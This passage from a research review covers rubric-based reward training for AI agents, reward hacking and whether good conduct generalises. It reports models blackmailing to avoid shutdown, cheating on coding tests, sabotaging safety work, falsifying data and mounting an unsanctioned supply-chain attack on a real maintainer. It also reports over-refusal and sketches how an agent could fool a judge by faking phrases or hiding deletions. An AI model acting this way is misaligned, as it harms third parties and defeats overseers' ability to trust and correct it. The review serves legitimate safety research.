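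They also found that a checker that makes fewer errors can do more harm. One checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, whether too high or too low. A second accepted close answers only on one side of the right one. It made fewer mistakes at the start, but the model trained with it ended up worse, probably because the one-sided errors taught the model to overestimate or underestimate.

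Wrongly rejecting good answers did less harm. Even a checker that rejected every English answer only delayed learning, because one of the models learned to answer in Chinese.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that most studies that find training robust to reward errors flip rewards at random, whereas real checkers repeat the same mistakes on the same tasks. Repeated errors are still fairly harmless if the policy cannot cause them. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, faulty tests accepted some wrong programs and raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on separate tests barely changed.

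This could reconcile the two sets of results on rubrics. The policy may have been able to trigger GPT-4o-mini's errors more easily than those of the cheap judges that worked well. Neither Mahmoud and colleagues nor Plesner and colleagues tested this explanation.

### Criteria about words and criteria about acts

For conduct, it is therefore important to know how the policy can cause the judge to make errors. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of how errors in checking an agent's work affect the agent, although the experiments with penalised agents described earlier come close. The following points are inferences from the results on written answers.

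A criterion is easy to fake if a judge can mark it as met by finding a phrase. Suppose a rubric requires a coding agent to check with the user before discarding edits, and the judge reads only the final message. The agent can pass by writing "I checked with you before cleaning up", whether or not it did. Judges already give credit for things an answer only implies, so a vaguer phrase such as "after confirming the details" might be enough.

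"I may be wrong" is true of almost any answer, so a model that adds it to every answer can meet a criterion for admitting uncertainty without telling the user which answers to doubt. The confidence rewards described earlier avoid this by comparing the model's numerical confidence with whether its answer was correct.

Other criteria require that something did not happen, such as "the agent did not discard the user's edits". The final message cannot establish this, so the judge needs the whole record of the agent's actions. If the judge overlooks the relevant command among hundreds of others, it will probably conclude that the agent complied and give undeserved credit. When a criterion requires an act, such as asking a question, overlooking the evidence makes the judge withhold credit that the agent earned. Undeserved credit was the more harmful error in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

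An agent could also exploit this kind of undeserved credit. It would be harder to catch if it put the deletion inside a script with a harmless name or spread it over many small commands. Training would reinforce these habits, because rollouts in which the judge misses the deletion keep their full reward.

Rubrics written by language models may make this worse, because the ones that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed gave prohibitions too little weight. Many rules about scope are prohibitions, so developers who generate rubrics automatically should check how much weight these rules get.

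Phrases are harder to fake if each one is tied to an event that a program can find in the log, because the sentence in the summary then gets no reward by itself. Yu and colleagues divide the work in a similar way for questions about images. A language model extracts a value from the answer without seeing the correct answer, and a program compares the two. For criteria that need judgement, they hide the image from the judge so that it cannot work out the answer itself and credit the policy for it. In their audits, these measures reduced the false credits a policy could exploit.

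For an agent, this would mean that a judge deciding whether the agent asked permission sees the log but not the agent's summary. This fits the experiment by Lu and colleagues, in which the judge's penalty stopped the cheating only when the judge could not read the model's reasoning. A judge of honesty would still need both the log and the summary to compare them.

A weak judge can still favour honesty over deception, as it did in OpenAI's confession experiment, apparently because true reports were easier to verify. This probably helps more with criteria about reports than with prohibitions, because an agent that breaks a prohibition benefits from leaving nothing to verify.

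### Changing the criteria during training

One remedy is to vary the rubric during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) first trained models on medical and scientific rubrics without this change, and had a stronger judge score their answers to new questions. In the medical run with the largest model (8 billion parameters), the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. Late in training, the answers were mostly headings and placeholder lists.

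Their method leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. All rollouts of the same question face the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, the stronger judge gave the 8-billion-parameter model these scores:

| Criteria left out | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

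Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were left out, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. Leaving out 60% did slightly worse than leaving out none. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad ones also did worse than no intervention, possibly because it concentrated the reward on the criteria the policy was already exploiting.

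To see why dropout might work, let δ_k be how far a rollout's mark on criterion k lies above the group's average, w_k the criterion's weight and f the chance of leaving a criterion out. The rollout's lead over the group then has

average = (1 − f) · Σ w_k δ_k

variance = f(1 − f) · Σ w_k² δ_k²

The average shrinks by the same factor for every rollout, and the later normalisation cancels this. The variance is large when the lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion and small when it comes from many criteria. A trick that satisfies a single criterion therefore gives a noisier signal than a generally better answer. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not a proven explanation. Similar criteria weaken the effect, because a trick can still earn reward from one when the other is left out. Leaving out similar criteria together improved the results further.

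One of the gains was on criteria close to conduct. With half the rubric's criteria missing, the largest model met 44.0% of HealthBench's context-awareness criteria, up from 31.3% with the full rubric. The 4-billion-parameter model did not show a similar gain.

Dropout weakens rules that should act as limits. If the reward for the result is always present but the deduction for discarding the user's edits is missing half the time, the average deduction is halved. In the earlier coding example, the full deduction would have to exceed about 1.11 instead of 0.56 to remove the incentive to discard the edits. A developer could keep the conduct rules in every step and vary only the quality criteria, but nobody appears to have tested this.

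### Attacking the rubric before training

Developers can also look for gaps in a rubric before the policy exploits them. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use one language model to write a bad answer that satisfies every criterion in a rubric. If a separate judge confirms that the answer has a serious fault, another model revises the rubric until the answer fails. This repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, the original rubric checked only that an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also placed Paris in Asia passed.

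The researchers tested the finished rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Grading with them identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written in a single attempt. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the improvement came from better criteria. Writing an actual bad answer mattered, since describing possible faults instead raised accuracy only to 71.7%.

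Policies trained with these rubrics scored highest in 13 of 15 comparisons. They also led in every comparison that corrected for length or style, which is indirect evidence that they relied less on padding. The researchers did not measure reward hacking during training. To test a rubric on conduct, an attacker would have to produce a whole record of actions in which the agent breaks a rule and still passes. This test would be useful for agent rubrics but much harder to automate.

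### Giving the judge an opponent to listen to

A third approach helps the judge during training. In the Google DeepMind paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one model act as both solver and critic on difficult mathematics problems. A weaker model judged whether the solver's answer was correct. If the judge's votes gave the solver a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r, so the critic gained by persuading the judge that the solution was wrong.

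Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge got worse at recognising correct answers. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 77.3% when training used the correct answers, and 74.7% with a critic, which closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, because without correct answers a developer can't tell when to stop training.

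The critic can also learn to fool the judge. In early experiments, its criticisms grew longer until it won almost every debate. Limiting them to 150 words prevented this but also removed some useful detail. In a similar experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, critics learned to win with spurious objections.

Debate looks promising for prohibitions, although the evidence for it so far comes from mathematics. A critic with access to the log could point to the command that discarded the edits, so the judge would check one line instead of searching hundreds. But the critic's reward also encourages it to accuse agents that did nothing wrong. If the judge believed many such accusations, the false alarm rate would rise, and the agent would be more likely to learn to do nothing.

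### Better judges and occasional audits

Training a judge to resist known tricks helps until the policy finds new ones. In one study covered by Gupta and Joshi's survey, retraining a judge on the strings that fooled it prevented all eight collapses that the original judge had allowed. A new search then found other strings that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

An occasional check by a more reliable judge can also limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a correct one at regular intervals. When the trigger was "Certainly", using the correct checker on one step in ten was enough to restore most of the lost performance, but preventing the collapse with "python" required it on every second step. In most cases the model kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Similarly, an agent might keep writing "I checked with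 you" in every report while learning to actually check.

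## Does conduct learned on some tasks carry over to others?

Even a perfect judge grades only the situations that come up in training, and users will put an agent in many others. Evidence from OpenAI's coding agents is mixed on whether good conduct carries over to those situations. GPT-6 Astra did well on tests that OpenAI built after training it, but earlier models learned to protect users' edits while overreaching more in other ways. Experiments that change only the conduct training show more clearly when good conduct carries over.

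### Rewarding good traits in 5% of the training

OpenAI ran one such experiment. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, had a language model write realistic conversations that test fifteen traits in twelve subject areas, including health, law and engineering. Several of the traits resemble conduct criteria:

- Truthfulness means making the strongest claim the evidence supports, without hiding uncertainty.
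- Corrigibility means finding out what the user intends and accepting correction or shutdown.
- Downside-aware planning means noticing hazards early and preferring reversible steps.
- "Constraint-honest pragmatism" means pursuing the goal without quietly breaking the rules or exceeding the authority that make the task legitimate.

Others, such as fairness and packing useful advice into a short answer, have less to do with how an agent reaches a result.

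Each conversation had its own criteria for what a good answer should do and which mistakes it should avoid. For example, a good answer about a risky firmware update would introduce the update in stages. The conversations involved competing interests, pressure or uncertain facts, so that a model could not do well just by refusing or sounding helpful.

The team trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing. One trained on OpenAI's standard mixture of reinforcement learning tasks, and the other on the same mixture with 5% replaced by the trait conversations. On new conversations of the same kind, the trait-trained model scored 0.61 and the standard model 0.41. The more important comparison used 53 other evaluations of faults such as deception, cheating and harmful advice. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage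 points across all 53. Thirty of the gains were statistically significant, and three evaluations got significantly worse.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also varied what the 5% contained and what it rewarded:

| Subjects in the 5% | Rewarded behaviour | Result compared with standard training |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve | The traits | Better on 44 of 53 evaluations, by 9.1 points on average |
| All except health and science | The traits | Similar gains on health and mental-health evaluations |
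| Health only | Beneficial behaviour | Better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, by 11.3 points on average |
| All twelve | General helpfulness and following instructions | No significant gain on ten selected evaluations |

The helpfulness run is the most informative control because it used the same conversations as the first run and differed only in the reward. With the trait reward, seven of the ten evaluations improved significantly. The health run had the most surprising result. The health-trained model scored 0.40 for not cheating on impossible coding tasks, compared with 0.14 after standard training, even though conversations about symptoms don't teach a model how to handle a failing test.

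The trait-trained model's behaviour also worsened less under pressure than the standard model's. A prompt that steered the models towards misleading medical guidance cut the standard model's average score on five health evaluations from 0.40 to 0.14, and the trait-trained model's from 0.46 to 0.34. After the researchers retrained models to give inaccurate and unsafe medical advice, the trait-trained model's score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08 points and the comparison model's fell by 0.36. However, this comparison model had gone through no reinforcement learning, so standard reinforcement learning might have given the same protection. Jagadeesh and colleagues call this result preliminary.

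### How closely the tests resemble the training

None of the 53 evaluations copies the training conversations, but a test can look different and still measure the same tendency. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this and treat it as part of their hypothesis. If a single tendency towards honesty affects many tasks, training it on some of them should improve conduct on the others.

Across 13 OpenAI models, the average rank correlation between alignment tests was only 0.11, where 1 would mean that two tests put the models in the same order. Doing well on one test was therefore, on average, a weak predictor of doing well on another, which suggests that good conduct is not mostly one quality. The trait score's average correlation with the other tests was 0.25, but its correlation with DeceptionBench, a public test of deception, was 0.84. The trait conversations therefore seem to measure much the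 same thing as a few of the tests and something quite different from most of them. These figures are rough because they come from so few models.

The gains were smaller on realistic material. The average gain was 3.6 points on the 16 evaluations that drew on real use of OpenAI's products. The other 37 must have averaged about 11.5. The realistic evaluations may have left less room for improvement, or the model may have recognised some of the artificial ones as tests.

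Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations and 2.7% of the time in everyday conversations, compared with 13.2% and 1.5% for the standard model. To remove this effect, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the models only where neither refused, and found an average gain of 0.11 across 20 evaluations. But the gain averaged 0.20 on the seven evaluations that used the same kind of conversation as the training, and 0.06 on the other 13. It disappeared on a test of scheming and a test of deceptive reasoning, so the model seems to have improved on those mainly by refusing, which is a mild form of the inaction trap. The model did not simply become more cautious, though, since its score on a test of unnecessary clarifying questions also improved.

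The evidence on cheating is mixed. In the comparison without refusals, the score on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.15 to 0.36. But when the researchers used impossible coding tasks to test a monitor, both models cheated in just under half of their attempts.

Jagadeesh and colleagues appear to have trained each version only once, so some of the differences could be chance variation between runs. The trait-trained model also scored 7 points higher on a software engineering benchmark, which better conduct would not obviously explain. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the three runs with a reward for good behaviour had similar results and the helpfulness run's results were close to the standard model's.

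### Training on the test, and teaching reasons

Anthropic found that training a model on situations very similar to a test can improve its behavior on that test but little else. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a failure of the Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. The team used Claude to generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, each with an unethical way to reach a goal, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate responses that rejected the unethical option. They also built a very different set of examples, in which Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma.

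| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that avoid the unethical option | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that also reason about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

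Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which put the model in many other situations. Training on the advice examples scored as well on the test as training on the largest set, with a fraction of the text, and gave the best overall result in an audit. Anthropic's released models showed a similar difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on the dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on the test also means the developer can no longer use it to detect a wider problem.

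Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right works better than only showing it the action. The most important step in preparing the advice examples was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misconduct rate in the test was 19%. The rewriting may also have improved the answers in other ways, so the experiment can't show that the reasons caused the improvement.

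The format of the training also mattered. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues largely attribute the blackmail to this. When they added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to some of the reinforcement learning chats, misconduct in the dilemmas fell faster, even though the tools didn't help with the requests.

In most of these experiments, the models learned by imitation, although the team reports similar effects when it used the same prompts for reinforcement learning. The researchers do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

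Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a colleague at Anthropic, was more pessimistic. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The remark comes from a statement of research priorities rather than a report of an experiment, but the team that made it investigates why Anthropic's models misbehave.

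Experiments elsewhere have had mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI before its later training. The effects of the documents about badly behaved AI tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason, and the kind of document made little difference on realistic chat and agent tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training against ten known failures, including deception. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not worked on and in longer audits. The agents had to raise scores on several benchmarks at once, which may have ruled out fixes that suited only one.

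### Does rewarded cheating spread?

Bad conduct can carry over as well. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that rewarded cheating can have this effect. They trained a model on documents that described ways to cheat, then on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training in which those cheats worked. As Jagadeesh and colleagues summarise the result, the model began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work, at about the point when it learned to cheat.

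The Anthropic team reduced this wider misconduct with inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it may or should cheat. Cheating then follows the instructions, so it is probably less likely to teach the model that it is the kind of model that breaks rules. The model still learns to cheat, however, because cheating still earns reward. Inoculation prompting is also hard to combine with conduct criteria, since a developer can't sensibly permit a shortcut and penalise it in the same task. It may suit tasks where nobody can detect the shortcut reliably.

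Other models have learned to cheat without becoming broadly hostile. When the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the Anthropic result with open models, the models cheated consistently, but wider misconduct appeared only in some models and runs. Another group trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of coding tasks with loopholes. Both learned to cheat frequently, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Yet in tests for sabotage and cooperation with malicious users, they behaved almost as well as before. They also cheated often on new tasks that resembled the training tasks, but much less on less familiar ones, where they often tried one exploit and gave up.

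One possible cause is that this group did not give its models documents about cheating that might have taught them to see it as part of a bad character. But Anthropic also saw the wider misconduct without such documents, when it described the cheats in the prompt. Another possible cause is the variety of the loopholes, since a model that needs many different tricks may learn a collection of techniques instead of a general attitude.

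The same researchers tried to increase misconduct on other tasks by adding a prompt that called cheating completely unacceptable while the reward still favoured it. The models cheated less for a short time and then resumed, and they didn't mention the prompt in any of the examples the researchers read. Misconduct on other tasks did not increase. A rule that appears in the instructions but not in the reward seems to have little effect on cheating or on misconduct elsewhere.

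### Mixing graded conduct with tasks that reward cheating

A developer who can't find every loophole might hope that grading conduct on some tasks will keep the model from exploiting loopholes in the rest. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They taught it five rules, including to be honest, avoid harm and never game an evaluation. This process, which researchers call character training, used documents about the rules, then example answers, and finally reinforcement learning with a judge that graded answers against the rules.

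The team then trained both the original model and the character-trained versions on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. On new programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, the original model's cheating rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to cheat. In a further run, about a quarter of each training step went to questions graded against the rules, including some about not gaming a metric, but cheating on the programming tasks did not fall.

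On short written tasks with an obvious way to game the grading, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same coding training. Their good conduct survived in tasks like those where the judge had graded it, but not in tasks like those where cheating had been rewarded.

A second experiment suggests how a model can still break a rule it has learned. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests of this kind, compared with 60% for the character-trained models. After 120 steps the rates were about the same. Rewarding the models for following the rules on some of the other prompts held the rate to 65%, which delayed the harmful answers more than it prevented them. A model whose character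 training left out the rule against harm resisted about as well, so the delay did not come from that rule.

When the character-trained models gave harmful answers, they first argued in 92% of cases that their rules did not apply, for instance because an improvised knife was only a small weapon. The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers. Anyone reading the models' reasoning could see these arguments, but on one set of programming tasks, monitors caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' cheating than of the original model's.

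Giving reasons for the rules made little difference. One version of the model learned only the rules, another learned that they applied because its constitution assigned them, and a third learned to derive them from loyalty to America. All three broke the rules at similar rates after the later training. This result seems to contradict *Teaching Claude Why*, but the third version's reason, "avoid harm, because America's lead in AI depends on trust", is rather weak. Kutasov and colleagues also didn't test their methods against a reward for misbehaving.

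Khursheed and colleagues worked with one model and ran the character training once for each set of rules. All the coding tasks were hackable, and all the graded questions were single exchanges. The researchers suggest that agent tasks graded on conduct, or more of them, might work better.

### Penalising the breach where it pays

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, checked conduct in the same tasks that reward breaking the rules. In one kind of task, an agent completes computing jobs, and its instructions limit how many requests it may send to an outside service. The software allows more requests than that, and sending more gets more work done. The agent can always finish the job within the limit, but it earns more reward by exceeding it.

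Shen trained a 4-billion-parameter model on such tasks, with and without a deduction of 1 for any breach. A program, rather than a judge, checked the record of each rollout. As with the penalties worked out earlier, the deduction has to exceed the difference between the best reward with a breach and the best reward without one.

| Behaviour on the request-limit tasks | Before training | Reward for work only | Reward with deduction |
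|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the job with no breach | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Gained reward by breaking the limit | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Used extra requests when the user allowed them | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |

The trained model used extra requests when it was allowed to, so it had learned to follow the stated limit rather than just to send fewer requests. The deduction was less effective when it started after the model had already learned from the work-only reward to breach the limit. It then reduced the breaches but did not remove them.

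The compliance carried over to different work. Shen tested the models on release tasks, in which the owner changes a validation rule after the agent has obtained a passing report, so the agent has to get a new one before publishing. The model trained with the deduction on resource tasks did this without a breach in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on work alone. Both completed all the work. When the tasks combined such changes with limits on resources, the gap shrank to 10.9 points. In the opposite direction, among models trained only on reporting tasks, those trained with the deduction broke resource limits for gain in 27.4% of attempts, compared with 45.2% for those trained without it.

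These comparisons somewhat overstate how much compliance the deduction taught, because part of each gap comes from the other model having learned to break limits under the work-only reward. But on one new type of rule, which set a separate limit for each account, the model trained with the deduction had fewer profitable breaches than the untrained model, so the deduction also taught some compliance.

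Breaches also carried over to other tasks. After training on work alone, a model used forbidden test answers in an outside machine-learning benchmark, while its untrained counterpart had excluded them. The model also learned to breach when only a quarter of the training tasks offered a profitable breach, though more slowly. With the same amount of training, the breach rate on the request-limit tasks reached 18.8%, compared with 81.3% when every task offered a profitable breach. After 128 updates, the rate with the quarter mixture was 97.9%.

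### What might explain the conflicting results

A simple calculation suggests one answer. Suppose a share m of the training tasks grades conduct and the rest reward cheating. Cheating costs l on a graded task and gains g on a hackable one, and the policy cheats at rates s_c and s_h on the two kinds of task. Cheating then changes the average reward by

(1 − m) · g · s_h − m · l · s_c

If the policy can tell the two kinds of task apart, it gets the most reward by cheating on every hackable task and on no graded one, whatever m is. The graded tasks keep it from cheating on the hackable ones only if the same habit determines its behavior on both, so that s_h equals s_c, and m · l is larger than (1 − m) · g. If a quarter of the training tasks are graded, the reward lost by cheating on a graded task has to be more than three times the reward gained by cheating on a hackable one.

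This fits the results of Khursheed and colleagues, because a model can easily tell a single question about its principles from a long coding session. In Shen's experiment, the deduction applied to the same tasks where the breach raised the reward, so the model could not separate the two. With only 5% of the training graded, as at OpenAI, the deduction would have to be more than 19 times the gain. Such a small share is unlikely to have restrained misconduct that the other 95% consistently rewarded. OpenAI's standard training probably did little to reward or penalize most of what the 53 evaluations measured, so a small amount of graded training was enough to settle the model's habits. OpenAI has not published how often its standard training rewards shortcuts. If it often rewards cheating on code, the health run's result on impossible coding tasks counts against this explanation.

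The format of the tasks may matter for a similar reason, since grading conduct only in chat makes it easy for a model to distinguish graded tasks from others. Kutasov and colleagues made this harder by adding tools to chats. But the format can't be decisive, because OpenAI's trait conversations, which included no tool use, reduced misconduct on a test of deceptive tool use from 91.3% to 67.8%.

It is harder to judge how much variety in the training tasks matters. The dilemmas that did not improve Anthropic's audit results were all of one type, while OpenAI's conversations covered fifteen traits. The health run shows that training on a single subject can be enough for conduct to carry over, but health conversations can combine uncertainty, pressure and risk in many ways. Variety of situation may therefore matter more than variety of subject.

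The experiments also used different models, and the starting model clearly affects whether cheating spreads. A more decisive test would train one model on agent tasks that all reward some shortcut, penalise the shortcut in half of the task types, and measure how often the model uses it in the other half, where it is still rewarded. Shen's transfer tests are close to this design, but the model no longer earned any reward when it was given the new tasks.

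## How can one tell whether a model respects a rule or only its grader?

Tests on unfamiliar tasks can show that good conduct carries over, but not why. A model may leave a user's files alone because it respects a rule, or because it expects a grader to penalise it for deleting them. The difference matters when nobody is grading the model.

### Three policies with the same training score

Suppose training deducts 0.6 whenever the judge catches the coding agent discarding the user's unsaved edits. The judge catches nine breaches in ten, and in the training tasks a breach never raises the chance of passing the test by more than 0.5. The average deduction is 0.54, so a breach never pays. Three quite different policies would then leave the edits alone and earn the same reward:

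- The rule policy treats the edits as off limits and ignores what it could gain by discarding them.
- The price policy has absorbed the average cost of a breach, 0.54, and discards the edits whenever the gain is larger.
- The grader policy does whatever it expects to score best, given what it thinks the grader will notice.

The three policies behave differently in new situations. If no permitted repair can work, discarding the edits might gain 0.8, which exceeds the 0.6 deduction. The price policy then discards them, as does the grader policy if it expects the same judge, while the rule policy reports failure. If instead the chance of detection falls to one in ten, the expected deduction is 0.06, and the grader policy breaks the rule for any gain above that. The price policy does not account for the chance of detection, so it behaves as before.

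| What changes | Rule policy | Price policy | Grader policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The breach gains more | No change | Breaches once the gain exceeds the price | Breaches if the grader would pay more for the result than it deducts |
| Nobody would see the breach | No change | No change | Breaches more |
| The barrier is new | Respects it, if it recognises that the rule applies | Breaches unless the barrier resembles one that carried a price | Depends on whether it expects the grader to check |
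| The model believes it is in a test | No change | No change | Behaves better if it thinks the test is about conduct, worse if it thinks only the result counts |

These labels describe patterns of behaviour, not motives, and a real model probably shows a mixture of them. A model could follow the grader policy without thinking about graders. If the judge in training regularly missed one kind of breach, the model might commit that kind out of habit.

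### Why a model stops

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run the most relevant tests. It built 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent has to break into a specified target as a security exercise and sees a summary stating that its earlier attempts failed. The forbidden shortcut is a supply-chain attack, in which the agent slips malicious code into third-party software to reach the target. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports how often eight models tried to deliver such code, and the main reason the models gave in their reasoning when they didn't.

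| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
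| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mostly because it found or expected practical difficulties, and it might have done so if the attack had been easier. A model that breaks a rule whenever the benefit outweighs the trouble and any penalty would also hold back when an attack is too difficult, so a rate of zero is compatible with having no rule at all. Astra usually cited scope or harm when it held back, but it attacked in about a third of the runs.

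Astra held back from the planted target described earlier even though the forbidden route was easier, which is evidence that it wouldn't break a rule for a small gain. But a model that respects only its grader would also have held back if it expected someone to be watching the target.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra's conduct changed with the information it had about the stakes. According to OpenAI, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When the prompt explained how inaccurate data would cause harm, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. The earlier rate would have produced about 34 cases, so chance can't explain the difference. A policy with a firm rule against falsifying data would not have done so even without the explanation. But the explanation may also have reminded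 the model of the rule or hinted at what the test was about.

### Stating the scope

An earlier round of AISI's simulations, which OpenAI included in its safety report on Astra, varied how clearly the instructions set the limits. Astra carried out the forbidden activity in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not specify whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The newer figure of 32% comes from a later version of the evaluation. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes several changes that made the simulation more realistic, so the difference between the two rounds does not show a trend.

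A thirtyfold drop from a change of wording is useful to anyone who writes instructions for agents. But it doesn't show which of the three policies a model follows, because all three predict it. The rule policy may have treated the absence of an explicit ban as permission. For another policy, a ban may increase the penalty for a breach. For the grader policy, a ban indicates what the grader is likely to check.

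The ambiguity in the instructions was realistic. According to OpenAI, the prompt in the July 2026 exercise on which AISI modelled its simulations listed the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope. AISI had also enabled live internet access so that the agents could download tools. AISI meant the simulated networks to be the only permitted targets, but a model that tends to treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed could read the instructions as permitting others.

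In a subset of runs chosen because they were more likely to provoke a breach, Astra considered scope in its reasoning every time. It often asked the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies (27%). In some of those cases, it recognised in its reasoning that the replies were automated.

The automated replies are more informative than the change of wording. An automated message does not satisfy a rule that requires permission, so a model that respects the rule should wait. A model that goes ahead anyway may have learned only to produce the request a grader looks for. It may also be weighing penalties against reward, with a large penalty for not asking and a small one for acting without an answer. Conduct criteria that reward asking, without checking what the user replied, could teach either policy.

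### Replaying the Mythos 5 incident

During that July exercise, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. It submitted the code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. The model called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

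In October AISI published a replay of the incident to test whether this belief explained the attack. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the harmful submission and added as many as 16 pieces of information, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope.

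After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 samples.

This is strong evidence that Mythos 5 did not follow the rule policy in this setting, since it could say that the rule applied and then break it. It also shows that interviewing a model is a poor test of how it will act. Six of the seven models in the replay often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

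Järviniemi and colleagues also found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in Mythos 5's reasoning about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the maintainer must be an AI because there was a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task. They acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is indirect, because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

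A model that weighs a rule against the result would behave this way if it gave the result enough weight. So would a model that follows rules only when it expects to be graded on them, if it expected the exercise to score only the captured data. Suspecting a test of its conduct probably had little effect on Mythos 5, which considered that possibility in only 2% of runs in AISI's larger evaluation. Later Anthropic models suspected such a test far more often and attacked far less, and AISI says it cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment.

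### When the model suspects a test

A test can understate the danger if the model thinks someone is testing its conduct, since it may then behave better than usual. The test can also overstate the danger, because a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may take risks it would avoid in reality. Researchers therefore have to distinguish these two suspicions.

Both suspicions often appear in Astra's reasoning. In 89% of its runs in AISI's supply-chain scenarios, the reasoning stated that the tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of the replay for this reason. Astra's attacks in the simulation still broke the stated limits of the task, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do to a real project. Dismissing them would be risky, however, because Mythos 5 also described real targets as simulated.

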